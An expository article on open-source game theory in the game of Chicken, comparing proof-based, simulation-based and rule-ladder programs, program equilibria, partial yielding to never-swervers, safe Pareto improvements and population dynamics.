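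When *A* meets *B*, the winner depends on the proof-length limit they share. If the limit is very short, neither finds a proof, so *A* swerves and *B* goes straight. Once it is long enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved, applies, so both programs find their proofs and *A* wins. *B* is *A*'s code with "swerve" and "straight" swapped throughout. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that two programs related in this way always make opposite moves, so *A* and *B* never crash into each other, whatever their limit.

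A longer proof search can also cause a crash. Suppose that cooperating means swerving, so that CUPOD swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will go straight. If two CUPODs meet and can search only proofs of up to ten characters, both swerve. With a long enough limit, each proves that the other will go straight, so both go straight and crash. Critch and colleagues also describe the opposite program, DUPOC, which goes straight unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. If two DUPOCs meet with a long enough limit, both swerve.

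About 100 computer science students and faculty were asked the DUPOC question in terms of cooperating and defecting. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% expected the search to find no proof and both programs to defect.

When searches are limited, a program can gain an advantage like *A+*'s by searching for longer. Suppose one version of *A* searches proofs of up to k characters. An opponent can prove that this search will fail by checking every string of up to k characters. Such a proof is enormous because the number of strings grows exponentially with k, but a version of *A* with a high enough limit would find it and go straight. Duclaux and colleagues link the question of how much shorter the proof could be to an unsolved problem in logic.

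The search is also slow, because trying strings in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that a program could try likely proofs first. If two DUPOCs started with the proof that they will cooperate, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer, at least with a search designed for the purpose.

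Limits also give opponents a reason to make their code easier or harder to understand. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, clear code helps against DUPOC, which cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can verify. In Chicken, an opponent that plans to swerve against *A* does better if its code is hard to understand, because it gets −1 if *A* proves that it will swerve and 0 if *A* doesn't. An opponent that plans to go straight against *B* needs *B* to prove that it will, since otherwise they crash. Its programmer should make the code as simple as possible, for the same reason that Schelling's driver throws her steering wheel where the other driver can see it.

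## What happens when the players simulate each other or react to each other's rules?

A program that can read its opponent's code can also run it. This requires no formal logic, and it works on opponents too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. The simplest such responder runs the opponent's program and plays the opposite of its move.

Two of these responders never reach a decision. Her program starts by running his, which starts by running a simulated copy of hers, which runs his again, and so on. Each run must wait for the one inside it before it can choose a move, and there is no innermost run, so the programs continue until the computer runs out of memory. A limit of ten layers does not help by itself, because each simulated program starts its own count from zero.

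### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix for programs that simulate each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a small probability e, his program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and copies its move. He compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

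Each simulation now has a chance e of being the last, so two such programs finish with probability 1. The interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026) gives the average number of simulations as (1 − e)/e, which is 9 when e is 0.1. When the programs stop, the innermost one cooperates and the others copy it.

A responder in Chicken can use the same trick. Let the *grounded responder* swerve with probability e, and otherwise run its opponent's program and do the opposite. Let s be the probability that it swerves against its copy. It swerves either because it stopped at once, or because it ran the copy and saw it go straight:

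s = e + (1 − e)(1 − s), so s = 1 / (2 − e)

When e is 0.1, each program swerves with probability 0.526 and goes straight with probability 0.474. The two programs draw their random numbers independently, so they crash in about 22% of meetings, and each has an average payoff of about −2.2. Drivers in the mixed equilibrium lose 0.1 on average, and two copies of the proof-based program *A* lose nothing.

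In Chicken, each layer of simulation reverses the move of the layer inside it, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma copying passes the innermost move outwards unchanged. The innermost program swerves, the one that ran it goes straight, the next swerves, and so on, so a driver's move depends only on whether her number of layers is even or odd. Oesterheld suggests in the interview that a clever compiler could recognise such a pair of programs and draw the number of layers without running any simulations. That would avoid the long running times, which *A failed solution to open-source game theory* names as a weakness of his program, but the drivers would crash just as often.

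Lowering e makes crashes slightly more common, and the expected payoff approaches −2.5. Raising e to 0.5 improves the program's payoff against a copy of itself to −1.1, but only because it then swerves half the time without simulating its opponent.

Oesterheld's original rule does better against a copy. Call it the *grounded imitator*: it swerves with probability e and otherwise does the same as its simulated opponent. With e at 0.1, the two programs compare as follows:

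| Opponent | Grounded responder's payoff | Grounded imitator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always-swerver | 0.9 | 0 |
| Never-swerver | −1 | −9.1 |
| Its own copy | −2.24 | 0 |
| The other program in this table | −2.18 | −2.27 |

The grounded responder never crashes into a never-swerver, because both branches of its code make it swerve. If it went straight by default, it would crash one time in ten and its payoff would average −1.9. Swerving is therefore the safer default for simulation, as it was for proof search.

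Proof-based programs beat the grounded responder. *A* goes straight because it can prove that this would make the responder swerve, whether the responder stops at once or simulates *A* and does the opposite. *B* cannot prove that the responder will go straight, because the responder always has some chance of stopping at once and swerving, so *B* goes straight by default. The responder therefore swerves against both programs and gets −1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Oesterheld found that the proof-based and simulation-based programs cooperate with each other.

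### Catching an opponent who goes straight now and then

Two grounded imitators both swerve, but the pair is not quite an equilibrium. Suppose one driver replaces her imitator with a program that goes straight with probability g. The other driver's imitator simulates her program, but the simulation draws fresh random numbers, so her program may swerve in the simulation and go straight in the game. When e is 0.1, her expected payoff is 0.1g − 9g². She does best by going straight about once in 180 meetings, which gains her less than 0.0003.

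His program might catch her more often by running more simulations. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes programs that do this. Each program first draws its number of layers. It then gives the players it simulates random numbers that make them stop sooner, so it can build an imaginary history of play and use that history to choose its move. If e is below one half, the expected running time is infinite, because the number of simulations at least doubles with each layer. But most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results has a finite expected running time.

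Longer histories do not always help. Cooper and colleagues show that an opponent can arrange her random choices so that all the simulations in one history give the same answer. If she goes straight with probability q, his program then detects it with probability at most q, however many rounds it simulates.

In Chicken, the worst he can do to her in response is go straight with the same probability q. Her expected payoff is then the same as against a copy that also goes straight with probability q. Mutual swerving is therefore not an equilibrium when T + S is greater than 2R, which is also the condition for copies to gain from randomising. With the main payoffs, her gain disappears as e approaches 0.

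The results change if both programs can read the same sequence of random numbers. Two grounded responders that used it to set their number of layers would always get the same number and so make the same move. They would crash 47% of the time, for an average payoff of −4.7. But programs that know which driver they represent can use the shared numbers to choose who swerves, and so never crash.

### Philipps's ladder of rules

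The grounded responder reacts to a move. A program could also react to the rule that produced the move, or to a rule about such rules. The legal philosopher Lothar Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, arranged these possibilities in levels, assuming that each player knows the other's strategy:

- Level 0 contains the 2 moves, swerve and go straight.
- A level 1 rule gives a reply to each move, so there are 2² = 4 rules.
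- A level 2 rule gives a reply to each level 1 rule, so there are 2⁴ = 16.
- A level 3 rule gives a reply to each level 2 rule, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

Nobody can picture 65,536 rules, but Philipps thinks people reason at level 3 whenever they object to somebody's level 2 rule and refuse to cooperate with anyone who follows it.

He names the four level 1 rules in Chicken after characters:

| Rule | Reply to a swerve | Reply to "straight" |
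|---|---|---|
| Soft | Swerve | Swerve |
| Righteous | Swerve | Go straight |
| Bully | Go straight | Swerve |
| Tough | Go straight | Go straight |

These are the four rules of Howard's metagame. Bully is another name for the responder, and Tough is the player who never swerves. Philipps has mixed feelings about Righteous, whom he compares to a driver who enters a junction on a green light although she can see another car coming from the side. It also disturbs him that Bully, who gives way to tough players and is tough with soft ones, does well in Chicken. The same behaviour would be irrational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

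He also shows how a computer could breed the rules. At level 1, "always swerve" is written as the pair swerve–swerve, and "always go straight" as straight–straight. Cutting each pair in the middle and swapping the second halves produces swerve–straight, which is Righteous, and straight–swerve, which is Bully.

### When two bullies meet

Any pairing that includes Soft or Tough has a definite result, because one player's move is fixed and the other reacts to it. The remaining three pairings are harder:

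- Two Righteous players can both swerve or both go straight without breaking their rules. Philipps sees no difficulty in this kind of case, since either player can afford to cooperate first and the other will follow.
- A Righteous player and a Bully have no possible result. If both swerve, the Bully should have gone straight. If he goes straight, so does she, and then he should have swerved.
- Two Bullies have two possible results. One goes straight and the other swerves, but their rules do not settle which is which.

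A Bully who commits to swerving first gets −1, so neither player wants to go first. Philipps concludes that the rules don't determine the outcome of this meeting. Two responders that simulate each other without a random stop get stuck in the same way.

One of the Bullies can break the deadlock by moving up to level 2. Philipps's *second-degree bully* goes straight against Soft and Bully, and swerves for Righteous and Tough. An ordinary Bully swerves for anyone who goes straight, so when the two meet, she gets 1 and he gets −1. She has the same advantage as a driver who knows that her opponent will predict her move and yield.

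The second-degree bully is the best of the 16 level 2 rules against every level 1 opponent. With the main payoffs, she gets 1 against Soft and Bully, 0 against Righteous and −1 against Tough.

If the other Bully also moves up to level 2, the stalemate returns, because each second-degree bully has a reply to every level 1 rule but now faces a level 2 rule. One of them could move up to level 3 and go straight against second-degree bullies. The opponent would then face a player whose move was already fixed, and would swerve as it does for Tough. But two third-degree bullies would be stuck again. Philipps notes that undecided pairings become more common as both players move up.

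This resembles the contest in which a version of *A* with a stronger proof system beats one with a weaker system. But two equally strong versions of *A* both swerve, while two bullies of the same degree have no instruction to follow.

### Danielson's moral robots

Philipps built on *Artificial Morality* (1992), in which the philosopher Peter Danielson wrote players in the programming language Prolog that could identify each other's strategies before a single game. Danielson wanted to show that morality can be rational, in the sense that agents who limit their pursuit of their own gain may end up gaining more. According to the publisher's summary, his moral robots did better than amoral competitors in a tournament of games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

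Danielson gave Chicken its own chapter, but the publisher's claim covers the games together, so it is weak evidence about Chicken. His best-known rules come from his work on the Prisoner's Dilemma. The philosopher David Gauthier had proposed a *conditional cooperator*, who cooperates with anyone who cooperates. Danielson asked why such a player should not exploit unconditional cooperators, and replaced it with a *reciprocal cooperator*, who cooperates only with conditional cooperators. In reply, Gauthier called this player a "moral monster".

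Philipps writes both as level 2 rules, so we can work out how they would do in Chicken against each level 1 rule:

| Opponent | Second-degree bully | Danielson's reciprocal cooperator | Gauthier's conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Righteous | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bully | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tough | −1 | −10 | −10 |

Danielson's rule differs from the second-degree bully's only in its reply to Tough. Defecting against someone who always defects is correct in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken it causes a crash, and the reciprocal cooperator loses 9. If that rule did well in a Chicken tournament, it must have faced few opponents who never swerve. Philipps is less hopeful about the game than Danielson's publisher, and finds fewer kinds of behaviour in Chicken that are both moral and rational. He argues that the best way to get cooperation is to promise in the Prisoner's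 Dilemma and to threaten in Chicken.

Sparing Soft can be sensible, even though it makes Gauthier's rule look the weakest in the table. Filan suggested to Oesterheld that it was sad for a program to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates when it could safely exploit that opponent. Oesterheld was not so sure. An opponent who knows the theory might choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with players who spare the first program.

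The second of those programs follows Gauthier's rule. In Chicken, a Bully gets 1 against the Soft program but −1 against the one that checks, because that program goes straight and the Bully yields. A player who doesn't exploit Soft gets 0 against both. Exploiting Soft therefore gives a higher average payoff only if more than half of such opponents are Soft.

### Cooperating with players who follow the same rule

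To end the stalemates, Philipps suggests that two players who follow the same rule should cooperate by default when the rule does not determine their moves. He considered using Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, but thought it too unclear to program. His own principle is "Birds of a feather flock together". Danielson had already proposed a more limited version.

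In Chicken, two Bullies who follow the default swerve and get 0 each. This is much better than the −2.2 that two grounded responders expect, and the default works equally well for two second-degree bullies. It also gives the same answer as Hofstadter's argument does for copies, without requiring the players to accept his view of reason.

A level 2 rule has only four entries, so checking whether two programs follow the same rule is less fragile than comparing their code. The hard part is working out an unfamiliar program's entries.

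But the default leaves several meetings unresolved. It does not apply to a Bully and a Righteous player, because their rules differ. It also does not apply when a second-degree bully meets Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, although their rules match in three of four entries. Two Tough players share a rule, but it already determines their moves, so they crash.

Two Bullies who adopt the default are not in equilibrium either. If one becomes a second-degree bully, their rules no longer match, so she goes straight and the other yields. She can also raise her payoff from 0 to 1 by switching to the simpler rule, Tough, because a Bully swerves for anyone who always goes straight.

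## Can an agent yield to stubborn opponents without encouraging them?

Every program that gives way to never-swervers has the same weakness as a Bully: it rewards an opponent for becoming one.

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other's code. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. Duclaux and colleagues specify that every permitted program must eventually output a move against every other, and that the permitted programs must include the fixed bots. A player in Chicken can therefore always submit the never-swerver.

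Two fixed bots, one that never swerves and one that always swerves, form a program equilibrium. An equilibrium in which both players swerve is harder to find.

### Why giving way invites stubbornness

Suppose that Row's program always swerves when it meets a never-swerver.

1. Column can get T, the highest payoff in the game, by submitting the never-swerver.
2. In an equilibrium, Column must therefore be getting T already, since otherwise she would switch.
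3. Column gets T only if she goes straight and Row swerves, so Row gets S.
4. If Column's program also swerves for never-swervers, the same steps show that Row gets T. But they cannot both get T.

Two programs that both swerve against opponents that never swerve are therefore never in equilibrium, including when one is a copy of the other. For example, two copies of the proof-based program *A* swerve and get 0 each, but either player could get 1 by submitting "go straight" instead.

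In the number-writing game, one program writes 1 when it foresees a 9, and writes 5 against its copy. A participant in an early online discussion pointed out that when both players submit this program, either could gain by submitting "write 9" instead. The program's designer accepted that this would matter in a tournament, where people choose what to submit. He was less sure that writing 1 was wrong for an agent that simply comes across a rock marked 9.

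### Swerving only for identical code

Tennenholtz's best-known program goes to the opposite extreme. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) traces the idea to papers by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

The Chicken version swerves against an identical program and goes straight against any other. If both players submit it, both swerve and get 0. A player who submits anything else faces a program that goes straight, so she can get at most −1. Mutual swerving is therefore a program equilibrium.

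This program gets −10 against a rock and against a program that follows the same rule but has slightly different code, since each program fails to recognise the other and goes straight. Critch calls the original equilibrium "highly fragile" for this reason. Two programs that fail to recognise each other get the worst result in the game in Chicken, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma they get the ordinary result of mutual defection.

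Other programs can cooperate with opponents whose code differs from their own. Oesterheld compares four that use proofs or simulations to check whether the opponent will cooperate, and finds that any two of them cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, given suitable settings. None of the four cooperates with the identical-code program. One of the four, DUPOC, goes straight unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. When two DUPOCs swerve for each other, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, because DUPOC never swerves for an opponent that goes straight. This also means that DUPOC crashes into any opponent that always goes straight.

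### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs players can get in program equilibria of any game. His result is called a *folk theorem*, after a similar result for repeated games. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007) summarises the original version, in which patient players who repeat a game can sustain any mixture of outcomes that gives each of them at least what she could secure against hostile opponents. If a player departs from the agreed play, the others punish her in later rounds. Programs can punish in a game with only one round, because they read the opponent's code before they move.

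A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to if she makes her best reply. In Chicken, the worst he can do is go straight, and her best reply is to swerve, so her threat point is S, or −1.

According to Tennenholtz's theorem, a pair of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if the players could produce it by randomising independently and each gets at least her threat point. To achieve such a pair, both players submit the same program, which contains an agreed move and a punishment for each player. Each program plays its player's agreed move if the two programs are identical, and otherwise punishes the other player, which in Chicken means going straight.

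| Agreed play | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Row goes straight, Column swerves | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| Each goes straight 10% of the time | −0.1 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Each goes straight 30% of the time | −0.9 | −0.9 | Yes |
| Each goes straight 40% of the time | −1.6 | −1.6 | No |
| Both go straight | −10 | −10 | No |

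The theorem rules out frequent crashes but very little else. Ordinary Chicken has three equilibria, but the program game has infinitely many, and some are plainly bad for both players. For example, if the players have agreed to go straight 30% of the time, neither can gain by submitting a safer program, because the other's program will punish her for it.

Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover outcomes that require a shared coin. In the main game, the best equal payoff is 0 with or without a coin. But with the second set of payoffs (T = 5, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100), a shared coin is far better for both drivers than separate dice. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem that allows correlated play, and proves another for programs whose payoffs shrink as they use more computing time.

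All of these agreements need an enforcement method. Cooper and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's proof relies on comparing code, so it is fragile in the same way as the identical-code program.

### Giving way most of the time

A driver does not have to choose between always yielding to never-swervers and always refusing. She can yield with some probability q. An opponent who commits to going straight then expects qT + (1 − q)P, compared with the R he would get if both swerved. Committing gains him nothing if

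q ≤ (R − P) / (T − P).

With the main payoffs, this limit is 10/11, or about 91%.

She can implement this policy by changing one line of DUPOC. Her program still swerves if it can prove that its opponent will swerve. If it finds no proof, it swerves with probability q instead of always going straight. Two copies of this program both swerve, for the same reason that two DUPOCs do. As long as q is no higher than 10/11, neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

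A program can't support mutual swerving if it gives way to never-swervers more than ten times in eleven, because the other player would then expect more than 0 from submitting a never-swerver. The table shows what happens at different values of q.

| Her chance of swerving for a never-swerver | The never-swerver's payoff | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.45 | −1.45 |
| 10/11 | 0 | −1.82 |
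| 90% | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| 50% | −4.5 | −5.5 |
| 0% | −10 | −10 |

If the agent yields to a committed opponent with probability exactly 10/11, the opponent is indifferent between committing and swerving, so the agent should yield slightly less often to deter commitment. If it yields 90% of the time, the opponent loses 0.1 on average by committing. Against an opponent that will commit no matter what, the agent then averages −1.9, instead of the −1 it would get by always yielding.

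A worse crash hardly changes this loss. If she yields as often as the limit allows, she loses (T − R)(S − P) / (T − P) more against a rock than she would by always yielding, which is always less than T − R. If the crash payoff were −1,000, she would need to refuse only one time in 1,001, and her extra loss would still average just under 1. A driver who always refused would lose 999 more than one who always yielded.

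The idea comes from the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. In a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, children learn to reject unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose the sum is $10 and a fair share is $5. A player who is offered $4 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if she accepted, so his expected payoff is slightly less than $5, and he would have done better to offer a fair split.

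A forum post on giving in to threats applies this to Chicken with the second set of payoffs. Its author takes the fair result to be 2 each, which the drivers can get by tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. An opponent who instead commits to going straight gets 5 if she swerves and −100 if she doesn't, so he averages less than 2 if her probability of swerving is below (2 + 100) / (5 + 100), or just over 97%. If she swerves 97% of the time, he averages 1.85. She averages about −4 against him, compared with −1 for always swerving and −100 for never swerving.

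### How does this change the choice between yielding and refusing?

Always refusing to swerve is worthwhile only if engineers, who commit because she yields, outnumber rocks by more than nine to one. Swerving 90% of the time deters the same engineers, and she loses on average only 0.9 more against each rock than if she always yielded, so engineers need only be 0.9 times as common as rocks for it to be worthwhile.

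In the example with 2% rocks and 10% engineers, she loses an average of 0.12 per meeting by always yielding, 0.20 by always refusing and 0.038 by refusing one time in ten. Partial refusal also works better than complete refusal when opponents make mistakes. If engineers misread her 5% of the time, partial refusal is worthwhile once engineers are slightly more common than rocks, whereas complete refusal required more than 20 engineers per rock.

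She treats all opponents that never swerve alike, so she doesn't need to know why she is facing a particular one. The forum post recommends this even when the opponent is a stone with "Threat" written on it.

These figures assume that opponents know her policy and that she will follow the die roll. If she would swerve whatever the roll, her real probability of yielding is 100%, and an opponent who understands this will commit.

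The opponent must also be unable to foresee the die roll. If he can, he will go straight when she is going to swerve and swerve when she isn't. If she yields 90% of the time, he averages 0.8. To deter him, she would have to yield no more than half the time, and would then average −5.5 against rocks.

She also needs some knowledge of her opponents. Duclaux and colleagues study *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent's code. Their example is an AI model that others can question but whose inner workings are hidden. Suppose a never-swerver passes for a swerver half the time. She yields whenever he deceives her, so to deter him she must yield no more than about 82% of the time when she sees through him. If he can deceive her more than ten times in eleven, she cannot deter him.

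Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma that greater transparency increased cooperation. Transparency could be less benign in Chicken, because it lets an opponent find out that a driver always yields.

#### Opponents with unknown payoffs

The right probability of yielding depends on how much the opponent values winning. Suppose winning is worth 2 to him instead of 1, but she doesn't know this and yields 90% of the time. He then expects 0.8 from committing, so her policy encourages him. To deter him, she must yield no more than 10/12 of the time, or about 83%, which lowers her payoff against a rock to −2.5.

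The forum post advises an agent who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs never to give in. One reader objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her knows nothing about its payoffs either, yet she should obviously swerve. The author replied that the advice was about players in a game. But the agent would then have to tell boulders from players, which the policy was supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, she would have to choose a probability of giving in, using her best guess about the opponents she is likely to meet.

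#### Opponents who commit regardless

An opponent may also decide to ignore her policy. One critic of the forum post argued that a threatener and his target face the same decision. Each wants to hold firm regardless of what the other does, so that the other's best reply is to give way, either by not committing (in his case) or by yielding (in hers). Each plan works only if the other side adapts to it.

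If neither adapts, she loses more than he does. He goes straight every time and she swerves 90% of the time, so he averages −0.1 and she averages −1.9. Both would have got 0 if they had both swerved, so he loses only 0.1 by defying her, and a small benefit from elsewhere, such as a fearsome reputation, could make that worthwhile. She can increase his loss by swerving less often. If she swerved 50% of the time, he would average −4.5, but she would average −5.5 against every rock.

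The critic acknowledged that something, such as cooperation among the targets, might break the symmetry in their favour, but thought that other factors might favour the threateners. The agent's policy is a good reply to opponents who choose their programs after learning how she treats those who never swerve, but it gives her no special claim to choose first.

#### Rival ideas of what is fair

Two drivers who both want to be fair may disagree about what is fair. Suppose both use partial refusal with q at 90%, but one thinks they should toss a coin and the other thinks they should both swerve. If each treats the other as an opponent who won't cooperate, each goes straight 10% of the time. This happens to be the mixed equilibrium, so they average −0.1 and crash once in a hundred meetings. Two identical-code programs that failed to recognise each other would crash every time.

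Drivers do worse when they disagree more about what is fair. Suppose each driver believes that she has right of way and that the fair result is 1 for her and −1 for the other. If her opponent insists on going straight, she yields at most 9/11 of the time, so that he averages no more than −1. If both drivers yield 9/11 of the time, they crash in about 3.3% of meetings and average −0.33 each. This is far better than the −10 each gets from a crash, but worse than the 0 they would get if both always swerved.

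Repeated clashes might persuade a driver to revise her idea of fairness. One reader of the forum post pointed out that if she concedes whenever others reject her view, they have a reason to reject it. If she never revises it, she will keep suffering losses from the disagreement. The same reader thought these losses could be small when two people divide a sum of money, but close to those from never giving in when a dispute has many parts.

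### Bargaining power against best replies

Some researchers expect very intelligent agents to avoid these conflicts by being updateless. Soto (2024) disagrees in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argues that an agent has to decide how much its actions should depend on what it learns about others. More dependence lets the agent respond better to each opponent, but also gives others more opportunity to exploit it. Being updateless lets an agent make this decision from the standpoint of its initial beliefs, but does not settle what those beliefs should be.

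A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argued that swerving for HawkBot, another name for the never-swerver, encourages opponents to become HawkBots, but going straight against it amounts to being one.

Yudkowsky objected in the same discussion that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to anything it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so learning cannot hurt it unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for knowing something. Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely, but he worried that agents with different initial beliefs would choose different policies, which might clash. He knew of no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would converge on compatible beliefs or on one idea of fairness.

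Another reader replied that agents should choose their decision procedures strategically, as if they were submitting programs. The reader proposed a program that first tries to agree with its opponent on a jointly good outcome. If this fails, the program limits the opponent's expected payoff to slightly less than the opponent would have got from the outcome the agent considers fair, and within that limit does as well as it can for the agent. The opponent then does best by accepting the outcome the agent considers fair. Soto objected that the opponent might instead punish any idea of fairness too far from its own.

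The algebra of Chicken supports Soto's claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. Swerving is the best reply to an opponent who never swerves, but a driver cannot always make that reply if she also wants mutual swerving to be an equilibrium. The algebra also shows that the trade-off can be mild. If opponents know her policy and she knows their payoffs, she has to drive straight against never-swervers only one time in eleven, which lowers her average payoff against them by less than 1. Soto and his critics disagree mostly about how often agents will have that knowledge and agree on what is fair.

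Soto doubts that greater intelligence will solve this problem. As an agent gets better at Go, it can beat humans more easily but not copies of itself, because the copies improve too. He thinks avoiding wasteful conflict is more like playing against a copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because one player's gain at Go is always the other's loss, while both drivers in Chicken want to avoid the crash.

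### Replacing the crash with something better

Agents can reduce the damage by making their threats conditional. A research agenda by the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, describes "careful commitments", in which an agent commits to carrying out a threat only if the other side rejects a particular compromise. Each side should prefer the compromise if it offers more than the expected payoff from the mixed equilibrium, which in Chicken is −0.1. A weighted coin that decides who goes straight and who swerves would satisfy both drivers if it sends each one straight between 45% and 55% of the time.

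The agenda notes that the method is brittle. If one side insists on a 48% coin and the other on 52%, both have committed themselves to carrying out their threats.

*Safe Pareto improvements* are meant to address failures of this kind. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this is guaranteed whatever the players would otherwise have done. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the idea for people who send representatives to play for them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties who would by default go to war over territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

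DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements into programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default program, which it would otherwise have used, and a rule for replacing bad outcomes. In Chicken, a renegotiating program works as follows:

1. It checks whether the opponent's program can also renegotiate. If not, it uses its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs used their defaults.
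3. If the result would be a crash, it compares its proposed replacement with the opponent's.
4. If the two proposals match, for example because both are "we both swerve", it plays its part. Otherwise, it makes its default move.

Their main example shows how yielding to stubborn programs can cause the failure. Two people have AI assistants that must agree on a meeting time. Each person prefers a different slot, but both would accept a third slot rather than not meet. Each thinks the other's assistant will probably yield to a program that never gives way, but insist on its favourite slot against any other program. Each therefore submits a program that never gives way, and they don't meet. If both programs could renegotiate, they could settle on the third slot instead.

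The programs still have to agree on a replacement, which could restart the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes that depends on the opponent's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, neither player has a reason to refuse outcomes that bring both players up to a minimum payoff. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff they could get in any *efficient* outcome, meaning an outcome that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other.

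In Chicken, the efficient outcomes include those in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, so the guaranteed minimum is −1, the payoff for being the only one to swerve. This is much better than the −10 from a crash, but it doesn't guarantee the 0 each would get if both swerved. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players won't always have a reason to agree on anything better than the minimum.

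The guarantee holds even if players have inaccurate beliefs about each other's programs, as long as they believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. Suppose that a driver's program never swerves by default, and her opponent's program yields to it. She then adds the ability to renegotiate. If his program now goes straight because of this addition and will not renegotiate, her payoff falls from 1 to −10. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider such a response implausible, since her program treats his exactly as it did before. The result also assumes that programs can read each other's code precisely and recognise whether it has the required structure.

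Renegotiation makes stubbornness less harmful without discouraging it. If an opponent will replace a crash with mutual swerving, a driver who goes straight by default gets 0 against a stubborn default and 1 against a driver who swerves, while a driver who swerves by default gets −1 and 0. Even if the replacement gives each driver only −1, a stubborn default never does worse than a yielding one against opponents who renegotiate. Drivers who renegotiate can therefore be stubborn with each other without crashing. But a rock cannot renegotiate, so a program facing one uses its default, and a driver whose default is stubborn gets −10.

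## What happens when many such agents meet, and when they can commit early?

Whether stubbornness pays depends on how many other drivers are stubborn. Suppose that drivers from a large population meet in random pairs and play Chicken once. A share n of them never swerve. The rest are responders that swerve for each other, like the proof-based program *A*. Their average payoffs are:

- never-swervers: n × (−10) + (1 − n) × 1 = 1 − 11n
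- responders: n × (−1) + (1 − n) × 0 = −n

In *replicator dynamics*, a standard model of evolution and imitation, a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average. If 5% of drivers never swerve, they average 0.45 and responders average −0.05, so never-swervers become more common. If 20% never swerve, they average −1.2 and responders average −0.2, so never-swervers become less common. Their share settles at 10%, where both groups average −0.1.

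### Why reading opponents gains nothing

The share of never-swervers would also settle at 10% if everyone else always swerved without reading their opponents. Responders in this population behave exactly like always-swervers, because they swerve for both never-swervers and each other. One meeting in a hundred ends in a crash, as in the mixed equilibrium.

Reading opponents' decision procedures helps a driver as long as some of them always swerve. A responder gets 1 against an always-swerver and 0 against another responder, while an always-swerver gets 0 against its own type and −1 against a responder. Both get −1 against a never-swerver. The always-swervers therefore die out, and the responders no longer have anyone to exploit.

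Responders cannot stop reading their opponents' decision procedures, because a driver who stopped would lose to every responder she met. If the computing time for reading reduces a driver's payoff by 0.05 per meeting, all the responders still read. Never-swervers then settle at 10.5% of the population, and the average payoff falls to −0.155.

The outcome is worse if the responders do not swerve for each other. If a responder gets a payoff of x against a copy of itself and always swerves for never-swervers, the share of never-swervers settles at (1 − x) / (10 − x).

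| Kind of responder | Payoff against its copy | Share of never-swervers | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* (swerves by default) | 0 | 10% | −0.1 |
| Grounded responder (simulates, with e = 0.1) | −2.24 | 26% | −1.9 |
| *B* (goes straight by default) | −10 | 55% | −5.05 |

When the responders are *B*s, about half of all meetings end in a crash. The *B*s crash into each other so often that never-swervers can become much more common before they do as badly as the *B*s.

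### Can programs that refuse to yield spread?

DUPOC goes straight unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve, so it crashes into agents that never swerve, but swerves when it meets a copy of itself, as does the copy. Its result against *A* depends on how long a proof each can search for. *A* swerves against DUPOC because *A*'s own proof search fails, and a proof that a long search fails may be very long.

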